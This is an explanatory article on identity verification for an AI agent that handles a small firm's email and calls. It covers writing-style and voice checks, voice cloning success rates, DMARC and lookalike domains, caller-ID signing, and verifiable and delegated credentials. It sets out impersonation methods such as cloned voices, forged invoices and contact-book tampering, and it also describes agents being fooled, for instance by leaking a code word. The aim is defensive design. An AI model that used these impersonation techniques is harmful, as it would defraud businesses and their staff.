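Zeng and Nini gave OpenAI's GPT-4o samples of a person's writing and asked it to rewrite someone else's text in the same style. The imitations mostly failed to pass as that person's writing. Zeng and Nini converted each authorship verification method's score into a log-likelihood ratio, which is positive if the evidence favours the claimed author and negative if it favours someone else. Most of the ratios were negative for all three kinds of text, though least decisively for email, and those from one method, AdHominem, were close to zero. A one-sentence instruction worked about as well as prompts that had the model draft plans and vote on them.

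This seems to be partly because GPT-4o used a more varied vocabulary than the real authors and repeated itself less. Some methods may therefore be detecting machine-written text in general rather than identifying who is behind it. If so, an owner who lets an assistant polish her emails could be falsely rejected because they no longer read like her.

Newer models produced one exception. Gupta and Ishihara gave six of these models three reviews by each of 100 people and asked for a new review of a different kind of product. Gemini 3 Pro got below the matching threshold 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%. GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never did. Much of Gemini's lead came from copying. Under each of two prompts, about 700 of its sentences exactly matched sentences in the sample reviews, whereas the reviewers' own reviews shared only 58 with one another. Gemini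 copied even when the prompt forbade it.

Gupta and Ishihara treat a forged email built from the owner's sentences as reuse of text rather than imitation of style. That is the right distinction for a forensic linguist, but it doesn't help an agent, because the email still passes as genuine. The agent can at least search its archive for whole sentences that reappear, although people do repeat themselves, and an impostor may have samples that the archive lacks.

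The 100 authors were also unusually consistent writers, chosen because each author's reviews closely resembled one another. Such writers are the easiest to verify, but for five of the six models they were also the easiest to imitate. These attacks were low-effort, and Gupta and Ishihara cite work by Alperin and colleagues in which more strategic attacks using open models successfully impersonated an author up to 78% of the time.

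None of these experiments tested letting the language model read a message and form an impression, which is what most agents would do. Human readers are a poor guide to how well that works. Zeng and Nini recount the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and then posed as her in emails to her family and friends for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he added them, but forensic linguists later saw that she had used them for a different grammatical purpose.

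Writing style is more useful for raising doubt about someone's identity than for confirming it. If a supplier's clerk has written short, misspelt notes for nine years and now sends three flawless paragraphs about a new bank account, the agent has a reason to check that the clerk sent them. The clerk may have started using a chatbot, in which case the agent has only spent time on an unnecessary phone call.

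### Voice

Speaker verification checks whether a recording is of a particular person's voice, much as authorship verification checks whether a particular person wrote a text. The owner first records a sample, about 30 seconds in some systems, and the software stores a list of numbers that describes her voice. When someone claims to be her, the software makes a second list from the new speech and accepts the claim if the two are similar enough. This works only for people whose voices are on file, so it can't help when a stranger calls and claims to be standing in for the accountant.

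Researchers usually report an equal error rate for speaker verification programs. A stricter threshold rejects more genuine speakers and a more lenient one accepts more impostors. The equal error rate is the value at which these two error rates are equal. Random guessing gives 50%. In *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs*, Thebaud, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured 0.89% for a widely used program called ECAPA-TDNN on a standard set of celebrity interviews from YouTube. At that rate, the program accepts about one impostor in 110 and rejects the real speaker equally often. *CoLMbo-SV* (2026) gives 0.34% for a newer program.

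Some language models now accept sound directly, but two studies found them poor at verifying speakers without further training. Thebaud and colleagues played pairs of recordings to six such models and asked whether the speaker was the same. Equal error rates ran from 22.6% for an OpenAI audio model of June 2025 to 45.1% for Gemini 3 Flash. Several models could tell a man from a woman more than 90% of the time, and they seem to have relied heavily on this. When both speakers in every pair were of the same sex, the OpenAI model's error rate rose to 38.9%. *Can Audio Large Language Models Verify Speaker Identity?* (Ren, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also found little ability in models that had not been trained for the task. Training helped considerably, but the models still did worse than dedicated software.

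Thebaud and colleagues got much better results by training a small language model to use ECAPA-TDNN's list of numbers as input, which brought the error down to 1.87%. As with logins, a dedicated check should produce the finding and pass it to the language model.

All these figures describe strangers speaking in their own voices. A fraudster posing as the owner can use a voice clone, synthetic speech made to sound like her. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From One Stolen Utterance*, studied an attacker who had a single clip of the victim, no more than 15 seconds long, and used ready-made cloning tools without adjusting them. A voicemail greeting or a video on the firm's website would supply that much speech. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, gave their attacker three open-source tools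 and 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers. They set their verifier very strictly, to accept one ordinary impostor in 10,000.

| What the clone had to fool | Speech the attacker had | How often it succeeded | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source speaker verifiers | One clip of up to 15 seconds | Over 96% | Wang and colleagues |
| Smart speakers | One clip of up to 15 seconds | Over 93% | Wang and colleagues |
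| WeChat's voice login | One clip of up to 15 seconds | 81% | Wang and colleagues |
| A national bank | One clip of up to 15 seconds | 45% | Wang and colleagues |
| 30 human listeners | One clip of up to 15 seconds | Over 68% | Wang and colleagues |
| A verifier set to 0.01% false acceptance | 20 minutes | 43%, 56% or 83%, depending on the tool | Hong and colleagues |

Even at the bank, which did best, clones got through for more than 69% of the customers within three attempts. The last row shows that a strict threshold helps little. The verifier's rate of accepting the wrong person rose from 0.01% to at least 43%, because a clone imitates exactly the features that the verifier measures.

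The usual way to detect a cloned voice is to run a second program that checks for signs of synthetic speech. Such detectors do well against the cloning tools used in their training. Hong and colleagues measured an equal error rate of 0.83% on speech from those tools and 24.84% on speech from eight newer systems that were not in the training data. The second test used only 326 recordings, but the gap is very large. Calls from places such as building sites are also noisy, and background noise alone raised the error to 16.24%, though training on noisy recordings reduced it to 2.55%.

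Vendors report better results. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper about one company's own detector, lists four rival commercial products with errors under 1% on ASVspoof 5, a public test set for spoofed speech. The figures come from a leaderboard that does not document which part of the test set it used. *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) tests a system that combines a speaker check with a clone check. The system's errors on the same test set ranged from about 1% to 24%, depending on the cloning tool. *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (2026) reports an error of 2.08% for another combined system on one data set. On a measure that weights different kinds of mistake by seriousness, that system did about ten times worse on ASVspoof 5 than on that one. A fraudster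 can choose his cloning tool, so the worst figure matters more to the joinery firm than the average.

Voice has lost most of its value as evidence of identity because it now costs so little to fake. Hong and colleagues put the price of cloning one voice with the commercial service ElevenLabs at about 73 cents, which is negligible next to a £4,800 payment, and one open-source tool needs about ten minutes of computing. A matching voice is still fair evidence when little is at stake, for example if the owner rings to ask what time Friday's fitting starts. A voice that doesn't match is a good reason to stop and check, although a bad line may also explain it.

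### A secret agreed beforehand

An agent's owner can prepare for having to call from an unfamiliar phone. While she is logged in to the team chat, the runtime picks a code word at random and shows it to her. When she later calls, she says the word, and the runtime compares it with its stored copy and gives the model a label with the result, as it would after a login.

Asking a caller for a prearranged secret word is a credential check, though it sounds like any other question to someone listening in. The runtime set the correct answer in advance over a channel it had already authenticated, and the model's opinion of the caller plays no part. The word has no connection to the owner's life or business, so an impostor can't work it out through research. Like a password, it proves that the caller knows the secret, and it would work just as well in a stranger's voice.

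The word has to be random for this to hold. If the runtime draws it from a list of 2,000 and allows three attempts, a guesser succeeds 0.15% of the time. If the owner chooses her dog's name, the word is no better than the answer to a security question. NIST has similar rules for passwords. A system must not prompt people to base them on security questions, must not store hints that a stranger can see, and must ask for the whole password rather than part of it. Another reason to keep the comparison in the runtime is that a model that holds the word might accept a near miss from a caller who sounds upset, or reveal the word.

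A spoken secret becomes unsafe sooner than a typed one. The customer standing beside the pond has now heard it, and a fraudster can ring the owner, pose as her agent and ask her for it. A list of ten words, each of which the runtime accepts only once, stops the customer from reusing an overheard word. A fraudster could still get an unused word from the owner and use it before she does, so she also needs to know that the agent never rings her to ask for one.

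The firm can agree on a code word with its timber supplier or accountant in the same way, but not with a stranger, because they have had no earlier chance to agree on one. If the accountant gives his code word to a stand-in, the agent learns only that the caller got it from the accountant, directly or indirectly.

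## Recognising a known contact by email domain, phone number or account

The joinery owner could register her own accounts on set-up day, but she can't do the same for everyone the firm deals with. The agent can recognise her timber supplier only by the address or number that comes with a message, and other companies run the mail servers and phone networks that deliver it. The agent therefore depends on what those companies have checked to tell who sent the £4,800 invoice.

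### How mail servers check the invoice

An email has two sender addresses. The reader sees one in the From line, and the sending server gives the other, a return address, when it hands over the message. A sender can put any address in either place, so receiving servers run up to three checks using records that a domain's owner publishes in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's public directory.

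With Sender Policy Framework (SPF), the domain in a message's return address publishes a list of servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether the message came from one of them. With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending system signs the message with a private key and names the domain that takes responsibility for it. The receiving server fetches the matching public key from that domain's records and checks the signature, which also shows whether anyone has altered the signed parts on the way.

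SPF and DKIM don't verify the address in the From line. A forger can register a domain for a few pounds, publish an SPF record for it, sign with his own key and still put the supplier's address in the From line, and his message will pass both checks. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) sets the current standard for preventing this. A message passes DMARC only if the domain in the From line has a DMARC record and matches a domain that SPF or DKIM has confirmed. By default, two domains match if they belong to the same organisation, so a signature from the supplier's subdomain for invoices would count. A domain's owner can require identical names, but nearly all keep the default.

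The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, published this version of DMARC on 20 May 2026, along with two companion documents on reporting. According to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026), a notice on the DMARC project's site, the update puts DMARC on the IETF's Standards Track as a Proposed Standard. It replaces a version from 2015.

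The change that matters most to an agent is how a server works out which domains belong to one organisation. Servers used to consult a shared list of endings, such as .co.uk, under which unrelated parties can register names. They now query DNS at each level of the name. Herr and Levine warn that both methods can pick the wrong level. If a server treated .co.uk as a single organisation, any firm with a .co.uk domain could pass as any other.

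### Reading the results

The receiving server records the results in a header, a block of technical information that travels with the message. Kucherawy (2019), in *Message Header Field for Indicating Message Authentication Status*, defines the format. For the supplier's invoice, it might look like this:

```
From: Oakyard Accounts <accounts@oakyard.example>
Authentication-Results: mx.joinery.example;
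    spf=pass smtp.mailfrom=bounce.billing.example;
    dkim=pass header.d=oakyard.example;
    dmarc=pass header.from=oakyard.example
```

The runtime should first check that the name after the first colon in an email's Authentication-Results header is the firm's own mail server. A forger can send a message that already contains such a header, showing passes for SPF, DKIM and DMARC. The runtime should therefore use only the header that the firm's server added, and that server should delete any incoming Authentication-Results header that uses its name.

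In this example, SPF passed for a billing company because the supplier sends its invoices through that company's servers. That pass doesn't show that the invoice came from the supplier, since the billing company's mail would pass SPF whatever the From address. DMARC passes because the DKIM signature is the supplier's own and matches the From line. A runtime that only searched the header for "spf=pass" would accept this invoice, but it would also accept a forged one that passed SPF for an unrelated domain.

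DMARC has four results other than "pass". "Fail" means that the domain has a DMARC record but neither SPF nor DKIM confirmed a domain matching the From line. "None" means that the domain has no DMARC record. In that case the runtime can check for a match itself, and if DKIM passed for exactly the domain in the From line, the evidence is about as good as a DMARC pass. "Permerror" usually points to a badly written record, and "temperror" to a temporary fault such as an unreachable DNS server, in which case the runtime can try again later.

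The runtime also has to extract the right address. The From line contains a display name, here "Oakyard Accounts", which the sender chooses freely. Herr and Levine call false display names an increasingly common attack and say DMARC doesn't cover them. A sender can also put several From addresses in a message, one genuine and one forged, hoping that the server checks the genuine one and the mail program shows the forged one. Most messages with several From addresses are abusive or unwanted, so the runtime can treat them all as unverified with little effect on legitimate mail.

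### What a pass proves

A DMARC pass proves that the supplier's domain authorised the message, but not which person at the supplier wrote it. Herr and Levine state that the checks don't validate the part of the address before the @ sign. The timber yard's mail server settings determine whether a clerk there can send mail as the director, and the joinery firm can't see those settings.

A DMARC pass also doesn't show that the mailbox's owner sent the message. A thief with the clerk's password can send mail from the supplier's own server with a valid signature, so the pass on the £4,800 invoice is very little evidence that the payment request is genuine.

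An outsider can sometimes pass DMARC without breaking into anything. Many domains publish SPF records that authorise far more servers than they use, and anyone who can send through one of those servers may pass as the domain. Herr and Levine also describe an attacker who controls a forgotten subdomain, publishes an SPF record for it and puts the main domain in the From line. The message passes under the default matching rule. The working group behind the standard debated dropping SPF from DMARC but couldn't agree. An agent can ask for more evidence when only SPF supports the pass, since DKIM at least requires the domain's private key.

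The label the runtime gives the model should be just as narrow. "Domain verified, writer unknown" is accurate, whereas "verified sender" may lead the model to trust the bank details too. Careful wording also matters because proof of identity made agents more vulnerable in the *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* experiments.

**Lookalike domains.** DMARC only stops forgeries of the exact domain, so it won't stop a fraudster who registers `oakyrad.example`, a copy of the supplier's domain with two letters swapped. He owns that domain, so he can set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC correctly, and his mail passes all three.

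The runtime can catch the swap by comparing the two names letter by letter. The model is less suited to this because it processes text in chunks of several letters and can miss a small change. Some lookalikes use letters from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic "а", which looks identical to the Latin one in most typefaces. DMARC requires servers to convert such names to a plain-letter form that starts with "xn--". If the runtime compares names in that form, the fake no longer resembles the original.

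Fraud is more likely when a sender's domain nearly matches the supplier's than when it doesn't match at all, because an ordinary stranger rarely has a domain one letter away from the supplier's. Honest firms do sometimes have similar names, though, so the runtime should flag the message and leave it readable.

### Matching the address with the contact book

Once it has the DMARC result, the runtime can look up the full address in the firm's contact book.

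| Address in the From line | DMARC result | How the agent should treat the sender |
|---|---|---|
| `accounts@oakyard.example`, on file | Pass | Known contact |
| `accounts@oakyard.example`, on file | Fail | Someone claiming to be a known contact |
| `dispatch@oakyard.example`, not on file | Pass | Unknown person at a known firm |
| `oakyard@freemail.example`, not on file | Pass | Stranger |
| `accounts@oakyrad.example`, not on file | Pass | Stranger, with a warning about the similar name |

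Matching a supplier by email domain works only because the supplier controls its domain and decides who gets an address there. If the firm's accountant uses Gmail, a DMARC pass for gmail.com proves only that Google sent the message for one of its users, and anyone can open a free account in a few minutes. An agent that matched the accountant by domain would treat every Gmail user as the accountant's colleague. It must match the whole address, and even then it relies on Google to stop one user from sending as another.

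Unrelated senders can share an email domain. Internet providers give addresses to their customers, and some billing services send invoices for thousands of firms from a single address, changing only the display name. Matching the whole address doesn't help with these billing services, because a fraudster can open an account under the supplier's name. The agent has to check something else, such as whether the invoice matches an order. The runtime should keep a list of shared domains and treat a domain as shared if it can't tell whether it is.

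### How often the email checks go wrong

DMARC helps an agent recognise a contact only if the contact's domain publishes a record, and many don't. Berezin (2026), in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, found that 458,467 domains on a list of the million most popular published DMARC on 18 July 2026. Of those, 46.9%, or about 21% of the whole list, enforced it by asking receivers to quarantine or reject all mail that fails. Chenard (2026), in *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience*, scanned nearly all of the top 100,000 domains on 14 August and found that 58.1% published DMARC. Of those, 64.0% enforced it, or 37% of all the domains scanned.

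The gap between the two scans suggests that popular sites do better, so the rate for small timber yards may well be below both figures. The enforcing share fell by 0.44 percentage points in the thirty days before Berezin's snapshot. In the most common record, which 58,064 domains publish word for word, the domain owner asks receivers to do nothing about mail that fails.

Whether a domain publishes a record matters more to an agent than whether the domain enforces it. If the domain publishes a record without enforcing it, a receiving server can still test the domain's mail, and the header will show a pass or a fail. But the domain hasn't asked the mail provider to keep failed messages out of the inbox, so the runtime has to read the header of every message instead of assuming it passed.

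SPF is more common. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found SPF records on 56.5% of 12 million domains. But SPF confirms only the return address, and the records can be faulty. Chenard found that 2.6% of the domains with SPF records had lookup failures, which can happen when a record depends on too many outside services.

Genuine mail can fail authentication checks. Suppose the accountant writes to an old college address of the owner's, which automatically forwards mail to the firm. SPF usually fails because the college's server isn't on the SPF list for the accountant's domain. The DKIM signature normally survives forwarding, so DMARC still passes if the accountant's domain signs its mail, but it fails if the domain relies on SPF alone. Mailing lists cause more trouble because many of them add a footer or change the subject line, which also breaks the signature. List software now commonly works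 around this by replacing the author's address with one of its own, so the message passes but no longer matches the author's entry in the contact book.

Herr and Levine tell receivers not to reject a message merely because its domain asks them to, but concede that few receivers make allowances for forwarded mail. Some genuine messages therefore never reach the agent, and it can't correct these rejections because it doesn't see them. Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), a fix that records the authentication results from before a message was forwarded, has not become widely used.

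Both scans read only published records, not messages, so they can't show how often genuine mail fails or fraudulent mail passes. A firm can estimate the first rate for each of its contacts from the old headers in its mail archive. Suppose a supplier has sent 400 messages and one failed DMARC. A forger who writes the supplier's exact address without access to its systems will fail almost every time, so a failure is about 400 times as likely from a forger as from the supplier. If a contact's mail always comes through a forwarding address that breaks the checks, a failure is equally likely from either and doesn't help the agent tell them apart. This is a reason to store each contact's usual result in the contact book. Herr and Levine likewise suggest that receivers consider a domain's past sending patterns.

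The second rate is much harder to estimate, because mail from a hijacked mailbox passes every time and a firm usually learns of the hijacking only when the real supplier asks why the bill is unpaid.

### Phone numbers

A caller can choose the number that appears on the firm's display, much as an email sender can choose the From line. Some callers do this legitimately, such as a business that shows its main number on calls from every desk. To address this, the US uses STIR/SHAKEN, a pair of technical standards for signing calls. *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal from the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, describes how they work. The phone company that puts a call onto the network attaches a signed record containing the caller's number, the company's own name and an attestation level, which is a grade for what the company claims to know about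 its customer. The company that delivers the call checks the signature.

Since 2021, TransNexus, a company that sells call-signing software, has published monthly figures from hundreds of phone companies that use its products. Its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that 54.8% of calls arrived signed, up from 42.3% in its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from April 2026* (2026).

| Level | What the signing company claims | Share of all calls | Robocalls at this level |
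|---|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer and has verified the customer's link to the number | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | It knows the customer but has not verified the link to the number | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | It knows neither and vouches only for having passed the call on | 8.0% | 7.8% |

The three levels add up to 47.5%, and TransNexus doesn't explain why this is less than the total for signed calls.

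Robocalls, which are automated bulk calls, made up 3.2% of all calls. Compared with that rate, an A roughly halves the odds that a call is a robocall and a C multiplies them by about 2.6, so either grade is weak evidence. A robocaller who rents his own number can also rightly receive an A, because the grade covers only his right to use the number. The robocall figures therefore don't show what the agent needs to know, how often someone displays the supplier's number without permission and still gets an A.

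An A grade may not show that a caller has a right to the number, because the signing company awards the grade itself and the technical standard lets each company decide what gives a customer that right. The FCC found that one company, Lingo Telecom, had given A's to a customer's calls solely because the customer certified that it was entitled to the numbers. The ten signing companies with the highest share of robocalls in TransNexus's data gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed. TNS, another company that analyses call traffic, reported in February 2026 that A-level signatures had become less reliable. One of its examples was SIM box fraud, in which callers route calls through a machine full of ordinary mobile SIM cards.

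In May 2026 the FCC proposed tighter rules. Under them, a signing company could award an A if it had assigned the number to the customer itself or had a certificate from the company that did. The proposals were still open for comment, so an agent shouldn't yet assume that an A meets them.

Requiring an A-level attestation would turn away far more genuine callers than impostors. About two thirds of the calls in TransNexus's August data came without one. A call loses its signature if it crosses an older network that doesn't use internet protocols, so coverage depends heavily on the route. According to TNS (2025), 84% of traffic between seven of the largest US carriers was signed and verified in the first half of 2025. Calls from abroad do worse, because under the FCC's proposed definitions the company that brings them into the country could not give them an A or a B.

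The joinery firm is in Britain and these are American rules, so most of its calls will probably arrive with no grade. Its agent should treat a displayed number as a claim. If the number matches the contact book, the agent can greet the caller as the supplier and say when the van is due. When a mistake would be serious, the agent can hang up and ring the number on file, because a fraudster who displays the supplier's number doesn't receive calls made to it. Ringing back doesn't help if a thief has the supplier's phone or has persuaded the supplier's phone company to move the number to him.

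### How a stranger becomes a known contact

For most contacts, the agent has no independent proof of who they were when they first got in touch. It can still save what it saw then and check later messages against it, a practice known as trust on first use. The term comes from programs such as SSH, which people use to log in to remote computers. SSH stores the remote computer's key on the first connection and warns the user if a different key appears later.

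Suppose a woman writes from a free mail address, gives her name as Mrs Patel and asks for a quote for a staircase. The agent saves her full address, the date and the DMARC result. When someone accepts the quote from the same address a week later, the agent can be fairly confident that it is the same person. It has never confirmed her name, but for a staircase it hardly needs to, as long as the person who changes the delivery date is the one who placed the order.

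The method is much weaker when a stranger uses a trusted name. If someone writes from a new domain as the purchasing department of a well-known hotel group and asks for thirty days' credit, a saved address shows only whether later messages come from the same sender. If the first message was fraudulent, trust on first use leads the agent to accept the impostor and suspect the real hotel group when it writes from a different address. The agent should save the name as a claim and check it against a source the sender doesn't control, such as a phone number from the hotel group's published contact details.

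The number of messages a stranger has sent is a poor reason to treat them as a known contact, since sending messages takes almost no effort. A patient fraudster can ask three harmless questions about hinges before sending an invoice. The assistant Mari gives a higher message limit to people it has talked to, which a fraudster may be able to exploit this way, though the limit covers volume rather than permission to act. Events that would cost an impostor money are better grounds, such as Mrs Patel's deposit arriving in the bank or the yard receiving oak that the owner is happy with. The owner can also confirm a contact herself, as she does when she copies the supplier's details from a delivery note.

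Each entry in the contact book should therefore show where it came from and when it was added. An address the owner typed in from a signed contract may look the same on screen as one the agent picked up from an incoming email, but only the owner's entry can help confirm who someone is.

For contacts on chat platforms, the runtime can store fixed account numbers and link accounts with a code, as it does for the owner.

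### When a contact's details change

A contact's address may change because a company rebrands, a clerk leaves or a supplier moves its billing to an outside service. If the agent treats every new address as an attack, it will repeat the mistake that left the firm without oak. If it transfers the old address's standing to any new address that claims it, an impostor can get that standing just by asking.

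An agent can treat a new address as a stranger's until it confirms the change through a channel already on file. If someone writes from an unfamiliar address claiming to be a known supplier that has moved to a new email system, the agent can write to the supplier's old address and ask. If the supplier confirms, the runtime links the two addresses. In the meantime, the agent can keep handling ordinary questions, but it should hold any invoice from the new address for checking rather than file it as junk.

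The invoice with the new bank account is different, because it came from the supplier's usual address and passed every check. Replying would repeat Doug and Mira's mistake of seeking confirmation from the suspect email account, so the agent should ring the number on file or have the owner do it. It shouldn't use a number printed on the invoice, because whoever wrote the bank details wrote the number too.

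A thief can also target the contact book. For example, a thief with access to the supplier's mailbox might write on Monday that the supplier has a new phone number, and the agent updates the entry. On Thursday he sends new bank details and invites the firm to ring and check. The agent rings the number on file and reaches the thief. To prevent this, the runtime should keep the old number alongside the new one and never use a detail learned by email to confirm another email from the same sender. Waiting a few weeks before letting a new number confirm payments would also give the real supplier time to notice.

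A phone number or email address can also pass to someone new. Phone companies reassign numbers that people have given up. If a former supplier closes and lets its domain expire, anyone can register it, recreate the supplier's email address and send messages that pass DMARC and exactly match the contact book. The runtime can't detect this from the message, but it can detect that the contact has been silent for two years. It should let a contact's standing lapse after a long silence and ask for new confirmation before the agent acts on anything important.

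## Verified credentials

A verifiable credential is a signed digital statement about someone that they can show to anyone who asks. The agent has nothing on file for the man who rang to say he was standing in for the joinery firm's accountant. He might also say that he works for Marsh & Cole, the accountancy practice the firm uses. Marsh & Cole knows whether this is true and, if it is, could give him a credential confirming it.

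The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes technical standards for the web, has a standard for them, now in version 2.0 (2025). It describes three main roles. The issuer makes a claim about someone and signs it, the holder keeps the signed credential, and the verifier receives it and decides whether to accept it. Here the issuer is Marsh & Cole, the holder is the caller and the verifier is the joinery firm's runtime. The caller keeps his credential in a wallet, an app that stores credentials and the keys that go with them. In simplified form, it might contain:

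```
issuer:       marshcole.example
claims:       name Daniel Reed; employer Marsh & Cole; team payroll
holder's key: 7f3a90...
valid until:  31 March 2027
status:       list 4, position 80213
signature:    made with the issuer's private key
```

### Checking where the caller works

A caller can't present a credential by voice, so the agent texts him a link. When he opens it on his phone, the wallet shows him who is asking and for what, and he agrees to share his employer's name. The runtime then makes four checks.

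The runtime fetches the issuer's public key and uses it to check the credential's signature. If the check passes, this shows that someone with the matching private key signed its claims and that nobody has changed them since.

**The issuer.** Anyone can issue a credential. The caller could register `marsh-cole.example`, publish a key there and certify himself as an employee, and the signature would be valid. The runtime therefore has to check that the key belongs to the real practice, for example by confirming that it is on the domain the owner copied from a signed letter of engagement. The issuer must also be in a position to know the fact it certifies. Marsh & Cole is the best authority on who works there, but a professional body is a better authority on whether the caller is a qualified accountant. W3C's standard leaves the choice of trusted issuers to the verifier.

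**Expiry and revocation.** The runtime compares the end date with today's date, then checks whether the issuer has withdrawn the credential early. In W3C's method, the issuer publishes a string of ones and zeros with one digit for each credential, and changes that digit if it revokes the credential. The runtime downloads the whole string, which has at least 131,072 digits, so the issuer can't tell whose credential it is checking. A revocation doesn't show up until the issuer updates the string, so if Marsh & Cole dismissed the caller this morning and updates its string at night, his credential will pass the check all day.

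Anyone with a copy of a credential could present it, so the runtime checks that the caller is its holder. It puts a fresh random number, called the challenge, in its request. The caller's wallet signs the challenge and the joinery firm's web address with the private key that matches the holder's public key in the credential. A recording of an earlier exchange fails because the challenge is different each time, and an answer the caller gave to another firm fails because the address is different.

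If all four checks pass, the phone that opened the link holds a current Marsh & Cole staff credential, but it may not belong to the man on the line. A fraudster could ring the firm, receive the link and forward it to a real employee with a note asking her to confirm her details. A link that expires within a minute or two makes this harder, and an employee who reads the wallet's request may be suspicious that a joiner is asking where she works.

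The credential also doesn't show that the accountant asked him to stand in or that he needs the payroll file, so a dishonest employee would pass every check. The runtime should therefore label him something like "current Marsh & Cole employee, errand unconfirmed", and the agent can send anything sensitive to the address it already has for the accountant.

### Proving one fact without the rest

The caller used selective disclosure when he shared his employer's name but not his own. A common method uses hashes, short codes that are easy to compute from data but hard to reverse. The issuer hashes each fact together with a random number and signs only the list of hashes. The holder gets the facts and the random numbers. To prove one fact, he sends it with its random number, and the verifier recomputes the hash and looks for it in the signed list. If the hashes didn't include random numbers, a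 verifier could uncover a hidden date of birth by hashing each of the roughly 36,500 dates in the last century and looking for a match.

Selective disclosure suits an agent well, because a manipulated model can't leak a date of birth it never received. But it also makes people harder to recognise. If next week's caller again discloses only that he works for Marsh & Cole, the agent can't tell from that whether he is the same man. It may recognise him anyway, because the simple version of the scheme shows the same signature and key each time, but this would also let two firms match their records about him. Issuers can prevent this by giving each holder a batch of single-use credentials, and some newer signature schemes let the wallet produce a fresh proof for every check. An agent that wants to recognise a returning caller should openly ask for an identifier and save it in the contact book.

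### Proof of a person without a name

A credential can use selective disclosure to reveal only that its holder is a person. Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues (2024) proposed such a credential in *Personhood Credentials*. Under their proposal, the issuer must give each person at most one credential, and the person must use it under a separate pseudonym at each service. A service can therefore recognise a returning holder, but neither the issuer nor several services working together can trace someone from one service to another. The proposal depends on AI systems being unable to pass as people offline or break modern cryptography.

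The best-known system of this kind is World ID, which generates the credential from an iris scan. It comes from Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI. In 2026 the company extended it with AgentKit, a toolkit that lets a verified person delegate their World ID to AI agents. According to U.Today's *World Launches AgentKit Beta to Bring Human Identity Verification to AI Agents*, one person can register several agents, and a website can see that the same person is behind them. The website can then set limits per person instead of per bot. Biometric Update's *AI agents inspire Skynet comparisons with fresh skins, more responsibility* reports the company's example of the problem these limits address: on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, a few people used large numbers of agents to promote particular crypto tokens.

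Once people can delegate the credential to a program, it no longer shows whether a human or a program is writing, only that some human registered the program. That is useful to a firm that offers one free site visit per customer, since a person with fifty bots still gets one visit. It does little against forged invoices, because the fraudster is a person too. With a separate pseudonym for each firm, he can mail ten thousand firms once each, look like a new visitor to all of them and never reach a limit. A mail provider that handled all his messages could limit the total, but a joinery firm can't.

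### Credentials that tie an agent to its principal

When the hotel group's software asks for a price, the joinery agent needs to know whom the software acts for and what it may agree to. At present the agent often can't find out, because the software logs in as if it were an employee. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, South and colleagues (2025) argue that agents should stop impersonating their users and instead prove what authority they have, while remaining recognisable as separate parties. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) builds such a scheme by adding agent credentials to OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind most "log in with" buttons. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) is developing an open standard to connect the principal, the authority the agent has received, and the particular running instance that is acting.

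Suppose the hotel's program presents a grant, signed by the hotel group, to order up to £20,000 of joinery until the end of March. The runtime checks the grant much as it checked the caller's credential, and also compares the request with it. An order for £30,000 fails that comparison, even though the program is genuine.

The check gets harder when the hotel's agent hands the job to another agent. Otsuka and colleagues hold that each handover should narrow the permitted actions, so the second agent might receive authority for £5,000 but not for £25,000. They also report that nobody has deployed a standard for verifying a chain of several handovers. For now, the joinery agent should accept a grant that comes directly from a principal it can identify, and ask the hotel group to confirm any grant passed on through another agent.

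Consumer agents pose a different problem, because thousands of people may use the same one. On 5 November 2026, Cloudflare, a company that protects and delivers websites, and Tools for Humanity proposed a framework for this called Trusted Agent Delegation. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* describes their example of Ezra, an assistant who runs errands for four clients. If one client uses Ezra to try to guess passwords at a bank, the bank can only ban Ezra, which also shuts out the other three.

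A website would choose one of four levels of user identification according to the risk. The right-hand column applies them to the joinery firm.

| Level | What the site learns about the user | What the joinery agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No identifier at all | Judge only the software, and answer general questions |
| Session | Which requests belong to one running instance of the agent | Drop one abusive session |
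| Account | A stable identifier from the agent's operator or a third party | Recognise a returning customer, or block one |
| Unique | An identifier from a third party that persists everywhere, such as a government ID or a World ID | Require it before a high-risk action |

At the account level, the agent can recognize a party it has dealt with before, but it has to trust the operator to keep its users apart. The top level may allow people to be tracked across the web, a privacy concern that Biometric Update notes. Its identifier stays the same everywhere, whereas Adler and colleagues required separate pseudonyms.

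The framework also requires an agent's operator to act against abusive users that sites report, much as email providers act on spam reports. Cloudflare intends to ask operators for evidence that they do this before it verifies them. To identify the software itself, Cloudflare prefers signed web requests, which don't show whether the user agreed to anything. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* makes the same point.

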